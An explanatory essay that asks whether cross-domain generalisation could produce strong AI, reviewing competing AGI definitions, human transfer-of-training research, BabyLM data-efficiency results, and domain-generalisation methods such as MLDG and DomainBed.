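# Could generalisation across domains produce strong AI?

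## The question and the terms it needs

Strong AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do, or quickly learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive work humans do. A chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else is not strong AI. People can use what they learned in one domain to learn another. For example, a schoolteacher who takes a job in a hospital's billing office, with no training in billing, is slow for some weeks but competent within months. She can already read and do arithmetic, and she has a sense of what colleagues want and some practice at finding out what she doesn't know. The question is whether machines that transfer learning in this way, and get better at it with practice, could become strong AI.

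Training adjusts a system using data, which may be examples to imitate or the results of the system's own attempts. Generalisation is doing well on cases that were not in that data. A domain is a family of tasks that share content and rules, such as chess, contract law or organic chemistry. Transfer is a gain in one domain that comes from training in another. Coverage is the share of possible test tasks that the training data already contains, exactly or in close variants. A system with enough coverage can get the same score as one that generalises well, and many disputes about general ability in machines are about whether coverage or generalisation explains a system's score.

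(Philosophers also know "strong AI" as John Searle's name for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. That is a separate matter. A system could do all of human cognitive work whether or not it had one.)

### What would count as strong AI

People test for AGI in different ways. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying that definition means comparing output job by job, regardless of how the system became good at the job. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, also considers how a system gets its abilities. In 2020 he wrote of AIs that generalise well enough to reach human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, including abstract ones with little data, such as running a company.

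*ARC-AGI Series*, an overview of the ARC Prize Foundation's tests for AI systems, defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans and can adapt to problems that neither it nor its developers had met. The definition does not include performance at jobs. In effect, such a system could learn anything a human can, from as little experience. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures this by counting the moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment on first contact and comparing that count with a human's.

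A system could pass OpenAI's test through broad training coverage alone. Suppose a company collected worked examples for each of several thousand occupations and trained a system on all of them. That system might outperform humans at most paid work but still need a new set of examples for each occupation that arose later. It would then pass OpenAI's test but fail ARC Prize's. ARC Prize accepts the economic definition as a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence, because developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill, which hides how well the system generalises.

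Chollet made the argument earlier in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), using chess as one example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that are useful for other tasks too, and an observer can reasonably infer general intelligence from the play. The inference fails for a program that reached the same strength in some other way. An economist could fairly reply that employers will not care how the skill arose. That seems right for wages and employment, but less so for timing, because a method that needs new data for every task can advance no faster than people can gather the data.

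The economic definition has also proved hard to apply. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so both firms needed a way to tell when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's changes. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. In October 2025 they made an independent expert panel responsible for verifying AGI, and in April 2026 new terms appear to have ended the clause. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published the day before those terms, keeps AGI as the company's mission but does not define it.

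Whether a system counts as strong AI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on performance and found no support under one based on skill acquisition. It stayed undecided under the economic definition because there was not enough evidence that the systems replace labour. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is more an illustration than a measurement, but it shows how two people can disagree about whether the same system is strong AI.

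### Training for every task, or carrying skill over

Ngo's definition depends on a distinction between two ways of building capable systems. In what he calls the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses earlier experience to handle new tasks with little or no training on them. He compares the task-based approach to how people use electricity, a powerful general technology that still needs a separate design for each use.

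Game-playing programs fit that pattern. ARC Prize exaggerates a little when it complains that researchers have had to rebuild their systems for each new game, whether chess, Go or poker, since DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm. But AlphaZero had to train from scratch for each game, and what its Go network learned did not carry over to its chess network.

Ngo treats the approaches as ends of a spectrum, because where one task stops and another begins is partly a matter of choice. In his example, AlphaZero trains by playing against itself and then faces human opponents, whose strategies differ from its own. (In DeepMind's published test matches, the opponents were other programs.) Self-play and play against humans can be counted as a single task, or as two tasks with some generalisation between them. Either way, the difference between them is tiny, and many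 of the jobs Ngo has in mind differ much more from anything a system could practise on.

In his account, how far the task-based approach can go depends on data. He expected it to produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach did, and he thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics if developers could gather the right data. He thought it would fail for the job of a chief executive, who sets strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Each of these tasks depends on the industry, the company's size and culture, its rivals, the governments it deals with and how all of that will change over decades. Developers cannot simulate that much of the world to generate unlimited practice runs, as they can with a board game. There are also too few real chief executives to learn from, because reinforcement learning (training on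 a system's own attempts, with a reward for success) often takes billions of steps even on far simpler tasks.

Ngo allows that an enormous effort might train a system directly for such a job, but he expects systems that generalise to get there well before. They would train on tasks with plentiful data, perhaps quite unlike management, and acquire skills such as planning and quick learning that are also useful in an office. His analogy is with humans, whose evolution and childhood included almost none of the work that adults now do for pay. There is plenty of text about running companies, such as biographies, case studies and transcripts of earnings calls. But a system that learned to run a company by reading would itself have generalised a long way, from predicting text to making decisions with consequences.

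In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler holds that an integrated and extensible set of separate AI services would already be general AI, with no single agent in charge of it. He pictures the set of all tasks as a space and each service, such as translation or engineering design, as a tile that covers part of it. Broader services make larger tiles. Similar tasks lie near one another, so a dispatching mechanism can send each request to the closest suitable service. Where no tile fits, the request goes to services that make new services. The first of these is a metalearning process, which has learned from many earlier tasks how to learn another, and it trains a system to fill the gap.Slower and more resource-intensive services sit behind it, doing AI research and searching for new architectures, training algorithms and datasets.

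He also expects diminishing returns from extending one system across the whole diversity of human knowledge, and finds it hard to imagine what generalisation within a single system could mean on that scale. His doubt was understandable when recognising faces, parsing scenes and playing Go each took a different network, but it is less convincing now. GPT-2, a language model from the same year, was trained only to predict text, yet it set records on several language tasks without training specific to them.

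Drexler's argument is stronger when he distinguishes learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for how fast she learns and an expert intelligent for what he can do. Learning and competence are hard to separate in humans, but AI developers routinely use a learning algorithm to produce a finished system that learns nothing further. The development process could therefore have the capacity to acquire skills while its products stayed narrow.

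Ngo is sceptical that task-based systems will scale as far as Drexler thinks. Yet Drexler's scheme also relies on generalisation, in the service that develops new services rather than in the services it produces. The developing service will meet tasks for which nobody prepared it, and its success will depend on how well it applies what it learned from earlier ones. The remaining dispute is about data. Drexler counts data among the first-use costs of filling a gap, but for a job like the chief executive's, the data may not exist.

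### How far skill carries

Chollet distinguishes three ranges of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task after training on a dense sample of old ones. An image classifier does this when it trains on many labelled pictures of cats and dogs and then sorts pictures it has not seen. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a fully self-driving car and a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee, and in 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached this range. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met, in any domain within a wide scope. The only examples he knew were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

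Some programs do not generalise at all. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position will never lose, but Chollet does not count it as generalising because it faces no uncertainty.

Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation by whose experience counts. System-centric generalisation is success in a situation that is new to the system, even if its developers knew of the situation and prepared for it by writing in rules or choosing suitable data. Developer-aware generalisation is stricter and requires the situation to be new to the developers as well. The difference matters for any well-known public test, where a high score may reflect the developers' insight into the test as much as the system's own ability to generalise.

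Mathematics gives limited help beyond the local range. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) divides generalisation into abstraction (forming a general rule from examples), extension (applying or slightly adapting a rule to similar new cases) and analogy (carrying a model over to a new domain or task). The main theories deal mostly with abstraction. One of them, the "probably approximately correct" framework, concerns guarantees that, given enough random examples, a learner's error on new data will be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. These guarantees hold only if the new data come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases.

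The teacher in the billing office has no such guarantee. Her new cases are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ in source or kind from the cases she learned on. Ilievski and colleagues judge the mathematical theory for extension and analogy to be less well established. Developers have no general theorem for predicting how far skill at programming should carry over into law, so they can only find out by training systems and testing them.

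### Getting better at generalising

Suppose a system trains on contract law and then does better at tax law than an untrained system would. This is transfer, and it may occur only because a fixed set of skills happens to suit both subjects. Meta-generalisation is getting better at generalising by practising it in many domains. A system with this property would do better at tax law after training on forty other domains than after training on one, even if the total number of examples stayed the same. It would also tend to need fewer examples for each new domain than for the one before.

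Meta-learning, the method behind Drexler's gap-filling services, trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new task from few examples. This may produce meta-generalisation, or only quick learning of tasks much like those in the training set.

For any learner, whether a person, a robot or a language model, we can ask how far its abilities extend beyond its training tasks, and whether that distance grows with the variety of training. If the distance stays fixed, each new domain of human work needs its own training, so the total training needed for strong AI rises with the number of domains. If it grows, learning each domain reduces the training needed for the next, and a system could reach the full range of human work long before anyone had collected data on all of it.

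Training on more domains can raise a system's test scores without making it generalise better. Let *n* be the number of training domains, *d* the distance from the test domain to the nearest of them, and *G*(*n*, *d*) the gain over an untrained system. Adding domains raises *n*, but it also tends to lower *d*, because one of the new domains may resemble the test. Meta-generalisation means that *G* rises with *n* while *d* stays the same, so showing only that scores rose with more domains does not establish it. There is also no agreed unit for *d*. Researchers instead keep whole domains out of training, write new tasks after training has ended, or search the training data for near-copies of the test. How far a result can be trusted depends largely on how carefully they do this.

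## Human beings as the existing example

The main reason to think that generalisation could produce strong AI is that it seems to have produced human competence. Ngo's argument from humans goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution and childhood trained people mostly on tasks unlike modern paid work.
2. People do modern work well anyway.
3. Skills learned on some tasks can therefore be enough for very different ones, with little further training.
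4. Developers could therefore build a machine in the same way.

Ngo describes evolution as "training" humans, meaning that natural selection gave the species quick learning, control of the senses and body, and social skills. Childhood then refines these and adds language and a detailed knowledge of modern society. He particularly emphasises abstraction, the ability to find structure that different situations share, because it saves people from learning about each situation separately. People can also explain their ideas to one another, so human abilities can advance within decades without genetic change.

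### Testing the steps

The first step holds as far as evolution is concerned. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that humans now fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale in machines they designed. Their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so human genes cannot contain instructions for building a moon rocket.

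The argument from human beings is weaker when childhood is treated as the training. Pupils spend ten years or more on reading, writing and arithmetic, which most office jobs use, and surgeons and lawyers train for years after that. Employers also design jobs around what people can learn to do. Some of what looks like generalisation in adults therefore comes from direct training in the skills their jobs require.

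People do modern work well only by human standards, but strong AI would not have to exceed those standards, so the second step holds.

Ngo himself raises the doubt, about the fourth step, that some particular feature of the ancestral environment or of human brains may have been necessary for general intelligence. One hypothesis is that people needed a social "arms race" to become intelligent enough to pass on culture on a large scale. He replies that developers could recreate most such features, including an arms race, in artificial environments and neural networks. Quantum effects in neurons would be hard to simulate precisely, but he thinks conditions in the brain are too messy for intelligence to depend on such effects.

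His reply shows that the step is possible, but not how much computing power it would require. Natural selection worked on the whole lives of a vast number of animals, and simulating even the relevant part might take more than anyone can afford. But developers can train directly for learning ability, whereas evolution favoured it only where it helped animals leave descendants. Ngo adds that evolution has had little time to select for skills such as mathematical reasoning, so there may be easy ways to improve on the human design.

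Psychologists have tested something close to the third step by training people on one task and measuring their performance on another, and the results are much less encouraging.

### How little trained skills carry over

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth asked people to estimate the areas of pieces of paper cut into various shapes. For comparison, the subjects had a card showing squares of 1, 25 and 100 square centimetres. They then practised on rectangles, checking the true area after every guess, and took the first test again.

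By the end of practice, the six subjects' average errors on the rectangles ranged from 0.4 to 4.0 square centimetres. When they were retested on triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size, their average errors ranged from 5.2 to 21.0 square centimetres, and two of the six did worse than before practising. Even among the practice rectangles, a person's accuracy often differed between two nearly equal sizes by more than chance would explain.

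For one subject, however, the average error on the other shapes fell from 28.0 to 5.2. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed this to a habit the subject had discovered during practice, correcting for a constant error, which was useful for any shape. They concluded that practice at one task probably improves performance on another only where the two share "identical elements", such as this habit or a remembered standard of size.

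Later researchers looked for wider benefits from activities that many people expect to sharpen the mind. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 participants in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019). They distinguish near transfer, to tasks similar to the training, from far transfer, to tasks that have little in common with it. They measure transfer with Hedges' *g*, which is how much more the trained group improved than the control group, in standard deviations of the scores before training. An active control group does another demanding activity instead of the training, which helps to rule out gains that come only from taking part in a study.

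| Training | Tests | *g*, all control groups | *g*, active control groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Memory (near transfer) | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Working memory | Reasoning, speed, language and similar (far transfer) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Music | Cognitive and academic tests (far transfer) | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Chess | Cognitive and academic tests (far transfer) | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The chess figure with active controls comes from only three studies. For working-memory training, the far-transfer effect fell to 0.01 once Sala and colleagues also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. They suspect most of the significant gains in this literature are false positives. The typical study had about 20 people in each group, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.30 would take around 175 per group.

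Transfer between tasks seems to depend on their similarity, much as Thorndike and Woodworth thought. In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a meta-analysis covering 2,375 children, gains on memory tests were proportional to how closely the test resembled the training. Intelligence, mathematics and language scores hardly changed.

Some researchers dispute the null result for far transfer. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of Sala and Gobet's 2020 paper on music, found a significant benefit and criticised how they had separated near from far transfer. Other evidence suggests that active and passive control groups perform about equally well. If so, the figures based on all control groups may be more accurate. But for working memory, the far-transfer gain in those figures is still only about an eighth of a standard deviation, before any correction for publication bias.

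### Why people still learn new work quickly

If trained skills carry over so little, it is puzzling that a schoolteacher can become competent at hospital billing within months. Much of the explanation is that the experiments measured how well people first performed a new task, not how fast they learned it. Thorndike and Woodworth noted that they had tested ability and not "the ability to improve". Practice at one task might help a person learn another faster without improving her first attempt at it. The teacher, too, would show almost no transfer if she were tested on her first morning in the billing office. The studies that Sala and colleagues combined have the same limitation, because they compared scores immediately after training.

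People also already have most of their learning ability before the training starts. Some people excel in several fields, and Sala and colleagues attribute this to superior cognitive ability, which lets them learn faster, rather than to transfer between the fields. Evolution and early childhood supplied much of that ability, and a few weeks of memory exercises would probably not add much to it.

Shared elements explain much of the rest. Sala and colleagues find it reasonable that learning analytic geometry should help with calculus, because the two overlap, but see no clear reason why learning Latin sentence structure should. The teacher's reading and arithmetic are shared elements, so she has already learned part of the new job when she starts.

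Abstraction can increase the number of elements that two tasks share. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of Alice and Beth, who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find addresses she has never visited, because the map is useful for every journey. The subject who learned to correct for a constant error did something similar on a small scale.

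The third step of Ngo's argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Humans mainly brought an ability to learn from ancestral life to modern work, and most people still need months or years of training in a new occupation. A machine that developed in the same way would need to acquire that ability from its early, general training and then get some experience of each job.

The human evidence reveals little about whether more varied training helps people generalise further. The meta-analyses examined one kind of activity at a time, such as chess or music, so they cannot show whether practice in many domains improves performance on new tasks more than practice in one.

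### Words heard and words read

Language allows a rough comparison of how much experience people and machines need. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, children can acquire language from less than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much data and still do worse than people on many tests. That report dates from 2023. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts the training text of current models at trillions of words. A model that reads ten trillion words has read 100,000 times as many as a child who hears 100 million. (Developers usually count tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so their figures are somewhat higher than a count of words would be.)

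Unlike the model, a child has an evolved brain, sees and handles the things people talk about, and gets answers to her questions. Much of the model's extra reading also serves purposes other than learning to speak, because its text covers many languages and professions that no child knows.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much language a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Its standard tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words of text. A model may go through the text up to ten times, and the rules set no limit on computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first round was the kind of language a child might plausibly meet, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

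The organisers found that the best entries in the first round beat leading large language models on tests of grammar and understanding. New training techniques and more passes through the text helped most, while imitating how a child learns, for example by starting with simple text, helped less. In the second round, average scores rose strongly with the amount of computation entrants used. Models can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but they seem to do so differently, by working over the same text many times.

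The latest round, in 2026, added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the track's best score on a test of English grammar was 80.75% on 6 May 2026. Models must pick the grammatical sentence from each pair, so guessing would score about 50%.

Edman and Fraser's model in *Qwenfant* (2026), which later led the track, beat their baseline by 11 points. They used a large language model to summarise the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. The method is useful, but it weakens the comparison with children, because the model that prepared the text had learned from far more words than any child hears. Edman and Fraser also note that some of the child-directed material lowers scores on standard tests.

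BabyLM covers only a small part of what a child learns. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 tests, which include grammar, some knowledge of the world, keeping track of objects in a story, and how well a model's behaviour matches human reading times. A model could do well on all of these and still be unable to learn a job. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has claimed more broadly that models generalise much worse than people. Developers can make up for inefficient learning by paying for more data and computation, but only where the data exist.

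### Whether humans are general at all

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans are not an example of general intelligence. They think people are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival and feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. Because a program that plays far better than he does is not especially hard to write, they consider him good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

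Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had already objected that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

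They propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence could learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure such a system by how quickly it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, although they drop the word "general" and do not use humans as the standard.

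Their argument weakens Ngo's less than it might seem to. Strong AI needs to cover the range of human work, not every computable problem, and Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can quickly learn many different things. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. But the theorem gives all possible problems equal weight, and the problems people face share a lot of structure.

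Negative transfer is a more serious difficulty for the generalisation-based approach. When a network trains on several tasks at once, the tasks can compete for its capacity and make it worse at each. If this were common, adding domains could reduce a system's ability to generalise. On this view, a system that has to both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry would probably do worse than a specialist at either task, unless it develops specialised parts inside. That may be true of peak performance, but a system could do worse than every specialist at the specialist's own task and still learn new tasks faster than any of them.

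Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, argues that human cognition is universal. He says people can reason about any mathematical object. They can also save working memory by treating a complicated system as a single thing, as when a chess player sees a long series of moves as one strategy, and they can extend that memory with pen and paper. He concludes that human limits are only quantitative, and he expects machines to become general suddenly.

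As evidence, Ruthenis points out that people always seem able to work out why an animal's behaviour succeeds. If humans were not general, he would expect to see animals such as octopuses carry out successful plans that nobody could understand. Neural networks complicate this argument because researchers can explain only part of how they work. Universality in this sense also requires little practical ability. Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, can in principle carry out any computation, but that does not make it useful for running a company.

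If Anyone Builds It takes a position between these two. Human intelligence is "not universal", since people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs, but it is far more general than the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not play draughts. On this view, generality comes in degrees and should be judged by how much a system can learn, not how much it knows. This fits the evidence on transfer better than either extreme does, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede on their site that nobody has a formal way to compare the range of environments and challenges that different minds can handle.

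## Rewarding a system for generalising to held-out domains

The studies of human training leave open whether practice in many domains improves generalisation itself. AI developers could train for that directly. Aaron Bergman described one way to do so in an online forum post. His plan has several levels, each built on the one before:

1. A language model trains on simple text in one language, such as English written for schoolchildren, by predicting the next word.
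2. The developer tests the model on complex English many times, with no training between tests, and then gives it its average score as a reward. The developer repeats this in French, Korean, Arabic and so on. The hope is that the model will get better at going from simple text to complex text, until it can predict complex Hindi after seeing only simple Hindi.
3. The developer treats the whole of level 2 as a single exercise and adds others like it, such as going from weak opponents to strong ones in many games, or from pictures of common objects to pictures of rare ones. Eventually the system might go from simple Python code to advanced programming.

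More levels could follow. Bergman, who says he has no experience of machine learning beyond linear regression, asked for someone to try the idea. He thinks a system could still only use information contained in its data, so no amount of English text would teach it Mandarin.

A commenter with more experience asked whether this was just training on complex text, with one big update instead of many small ones. Bergman replied that the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would stay fixed during the tests. He also imagined separate parameters for each level, so that the reward would change only the ones that control generalising.

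The commenter seems right about French and Korean. Once a score on complex French has changed the model, complex French is part of its training, and only Hindi is still a real test. The reward is therefore useful only if it makes the model better at Hindi than ordinary training on the same French and Korean text would. Researchers have made this comparison many times, though mostly with images.

### One step of training

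In domain generalisation, researchers train a model on labelled data from several source domains, then test it on a target domain it has seen no data from. All the domains share one task, such as naming the object in a picture, and differ in things like drawing style, so they are much more alike than chess and contract law.

The method most like Bergman's is meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), which Li, Yang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Generalize*. It has no separate parameters for generalising. The symbol θ stands for all the model's parameters, and a loss is a measure of error, so lower is better. Each training step goes as follows:

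1. Split the source domains into a meta-train group and a meta-test group.
2. Calculate *F*(θ), the average loss on the meta-train group, and its gradient ∇*F*(θ), the direction in which that loss rises fastest.
3. Take a trial step of size α against the gradient, to θ′ = θ − α∇*F*(θ).
4. Calculate *G*(θ′), the average loss on the meta-test group after the trial step.
5. Return to θ and make the real update, with step size γ, in the direction that reduces *F*(θ) + β*G*(θ − α∇*F*(θ)). The weight β sets how much the meta-test loss counts.

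Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, with invented losses *F*(θ) = (θ − 2)² and *G*(θ) = (θ − 4)². θ starts at 0, with α = γ = 0.1 and β = 1. The slope of *F* is 2(0 − 2) = −4, so the trial step moves θ to 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. *G* falls from 16 to (0.4 − 4)² = 12.96, so the step that reduced the loss on the first group also reduced it on the second.

For the real update, the slope of the whole objective is −4 + 2(0.4 − 4) × (1 − 0.1 × 2) = −9.76. The factor (1 − 0.1 × 2) appears because changing θ also changes where the trial step lands. The new θ is 0.976, which lowers *F* from 4 to about 1.05 and *G* from 16 to about 9.14.

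At θ = 3, a trial step that lowers *F* moves θ to 2.8 and raises *G* from 1 to 1.44, and the objective penalises this rise. With a single parameter, there are few ways to avoid such a conflict between the two groups, but a real network has millions of parameters. It might recognise dogs in photographs by their fur texture, which is no use for sketches, or by their outline, which works for both.

Li and colleagues show why MLDG should favour the outline. For small α, the objective is approximately *F*(θ) + β*G*(θ) − αβ∇*F*(θ)·∇*G*(θ). Minimising the first two terms is ordinary training on all the source domains. The last term rewards the model when the two gradients point the same way, which means that improving on one group of domains also improves performance on the other.

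### Photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches

Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, a collection of 9,991 images of seven kinds of object, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, starting from AlexNet, a network already trained to classify photographs. They also ran a version with α = 0, which keeps the two losses but removes the trial step.

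| Unseen style | Pooled training | MLDG with α = 0 | MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 64.91% | 64.37% | 66.23% |
| Cartoon | 64.28% | 65.39% | 66.88% |
| Photo | 86.67% | 86.67% | 88.00% |
| Sketch | 53.08% | 55.29% | 58.96% |
| Average | 67.24% | 67.93% | 70.01% |

MLDG scored 2.8 points higher than pooled training (ordinary training on all three styles together), and about 2.1 of those points came from the trial step. This is encouraging for Bergman's idea, because the α = 0 version used the same pictures without the extra pressure to generalise. But the gain is small, and Li and colleagues give no error margins for it.

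Another test of MLDG used the cart-pole problem, in which a program moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The program trained on six pole lengths and was then tested on three others. Out of a possible 200, MLDG averaged 165.34 and pooled training 97.39. A program that trained on only one length, for the same total number of games, scored 133.74, so variety seems to have made ordinary training worse, though pooled results varied greatly between runs. When the cart's mass varied as well, pooled training scored 144.21, higher than the 98.22 from training in a single environment, and MLDG scored 170.81.

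### The comparison under equal tuning

Results like these depend on how researchers choose each method's settings, such as α and β. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a testbed called DomainBed to compare methods on equal terms. In the first version of their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image collections. MLDG averaged 66.8% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with 67.0% for pooled training.

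Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) then expanded the study to fourteen methods and 58,000 networks. For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and repeated everything three times. They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations. One uses data from the held-out domain, which makes the test unfair but shows how much a better choice could help.

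| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Pooled training | MLDG | CORAL (highest average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training domains | 66.6% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| A training domain left out in turn | 63.2% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| The test domain itself | 68.7% | 68.7% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat pooled training by more than one point. CORAL, which trains a network so that its internal features have similar statistics in every domain, leads by 1.8 points in the second row, but they found no statistically significant improvement for any method. On PACS, with the first way of choosing, MLDG scored 84.9% and pooled training scored 85.5%.

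The choice of network mattered more. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one of the same family raised the pooled average by 3.7 points. With the larger network, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning, pooled training on PACS scored about 18 points higher than in Li and colleagues' test. MLDG added nothing measurable to this stronger system, even if it had helped a weaker one.

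The second row of the table is also relevant to Bergman's proposal, because choosing settings by accuracy on a left-out domain is a crude reward for generalising. Like his reward, it uses only a final score. All fourteen methods did worse on average when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings this way than when they chose them using held-back images from the training domains. For pooled training, more than half of the drop came from one artificial collection, in which the colour of a digit is an unreliable clue to its label. The result therefore doesn't support such a reward, but it is only weak evidence against one.

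Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz qualify their negative result by pointing out that nobody can prove that a method fails to beat ordinary training in general, only that it fails in a particular setting.

### Newer methods and larger models

Most comparisons from 2026 agree with DomainBed. For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on video, sound and other signals, and judged the gains from eight specialised methods to be marginal. When the task was to classify a speaker's sentiment as positive or negative, the best method scored 66.60% and pooled training scored 65.63%.

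Some of the specialised methods' gains were more than marginal. In diagnosing motor faults, one method scored 78.23%, compared with 69.90% for pooled training. But the method that did best on kitchen videos with sound did slightly worse than pooled training on the motors. Specialised methods can therefore help with some changes of domain, but a developer who does not know what the new domain will be like cannot tell which method to use. A model trained on the target motors themselves scored 99.87%, so there was also plenty of room to improve.

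*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a method that rescales a network's features. The method scored between 0.77 and 2.96 points below ordinary training on four image collections, although the differences were not statistically conclusive. Similarly, *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (2026) found that training a model to ignore recording conditions did not consistently help it identify languages under new ones.

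Large pre-trained models such as CLIP, which learned from images and captions gathered from the web, have made the older image tests less informative. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports an average of 98.59% on PACS for a classifier built on one such model. Its method had little or no advantage over pooled training for the largest models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the standard tests may be too easy for these models because their training data contained similar images.

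Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested that suspicion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They filtered a large web collection down to 57 million natural images, mostly photographs, and trained a CLIP model on them from scratch. It recognised 17.81% of the objects in sketches, paintings and other renditions. A model trained on 57 million unfiltered images recognised 39.58%, even though the filtered model did slightly better on natural images. More than half of the unfiltered model's apparent generalisation therefore came from having trained on images in similar styles. Removing only near-copies of the test pictures would not have revealed this, because other drawings in those styles would have remained in the training data.

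Researchers can keep using the older collections by separating out the images that pre-training has made easy. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) does this by scoring how well a pre-trained model already matches each image with its label. Most of the labels on the lowest-scoring images were wrong, so some of the remaining difficulty in these tests comes from labelling mistakes.

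### What variety adds without a reward

Even if the reward adds little, varied data might help by itself. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training CLIP models on different mixtures of styles while keeping the amount of data about the same. A model trained almost entirely on natural images recognised 19.5% of the test sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%, and a model also trained on sketches of the same objects scored 44.3%. The added variety therefore closed a little over two-fifths of the gap between the first and last models.

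Models failed on quickdraw images, which are very rough drawings, however varied their training. Training a model on sketches of only some of the objects could even make it slightly worse at recognising sketches of the rest. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches with only those objects. When they used sketches of unrelated objects instead, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

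The rise from 19.5% to 30.1% is not clear evidence of meta-generalisation. Clip art is closer to a sketch than a photograph is, so adding it also made the training data more similar to the test data. Kempf and colleagues found that some added styles helped much more than others, which suggests that this similarity matters.

*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) varies the number of source domains from one to six and finds that more domains usually reduce the generalisation error. But it defines that error as the test error minus the training error. This difference could shrink because more varied pictures are harder to learn, even if the model gets no better at the unseen style.

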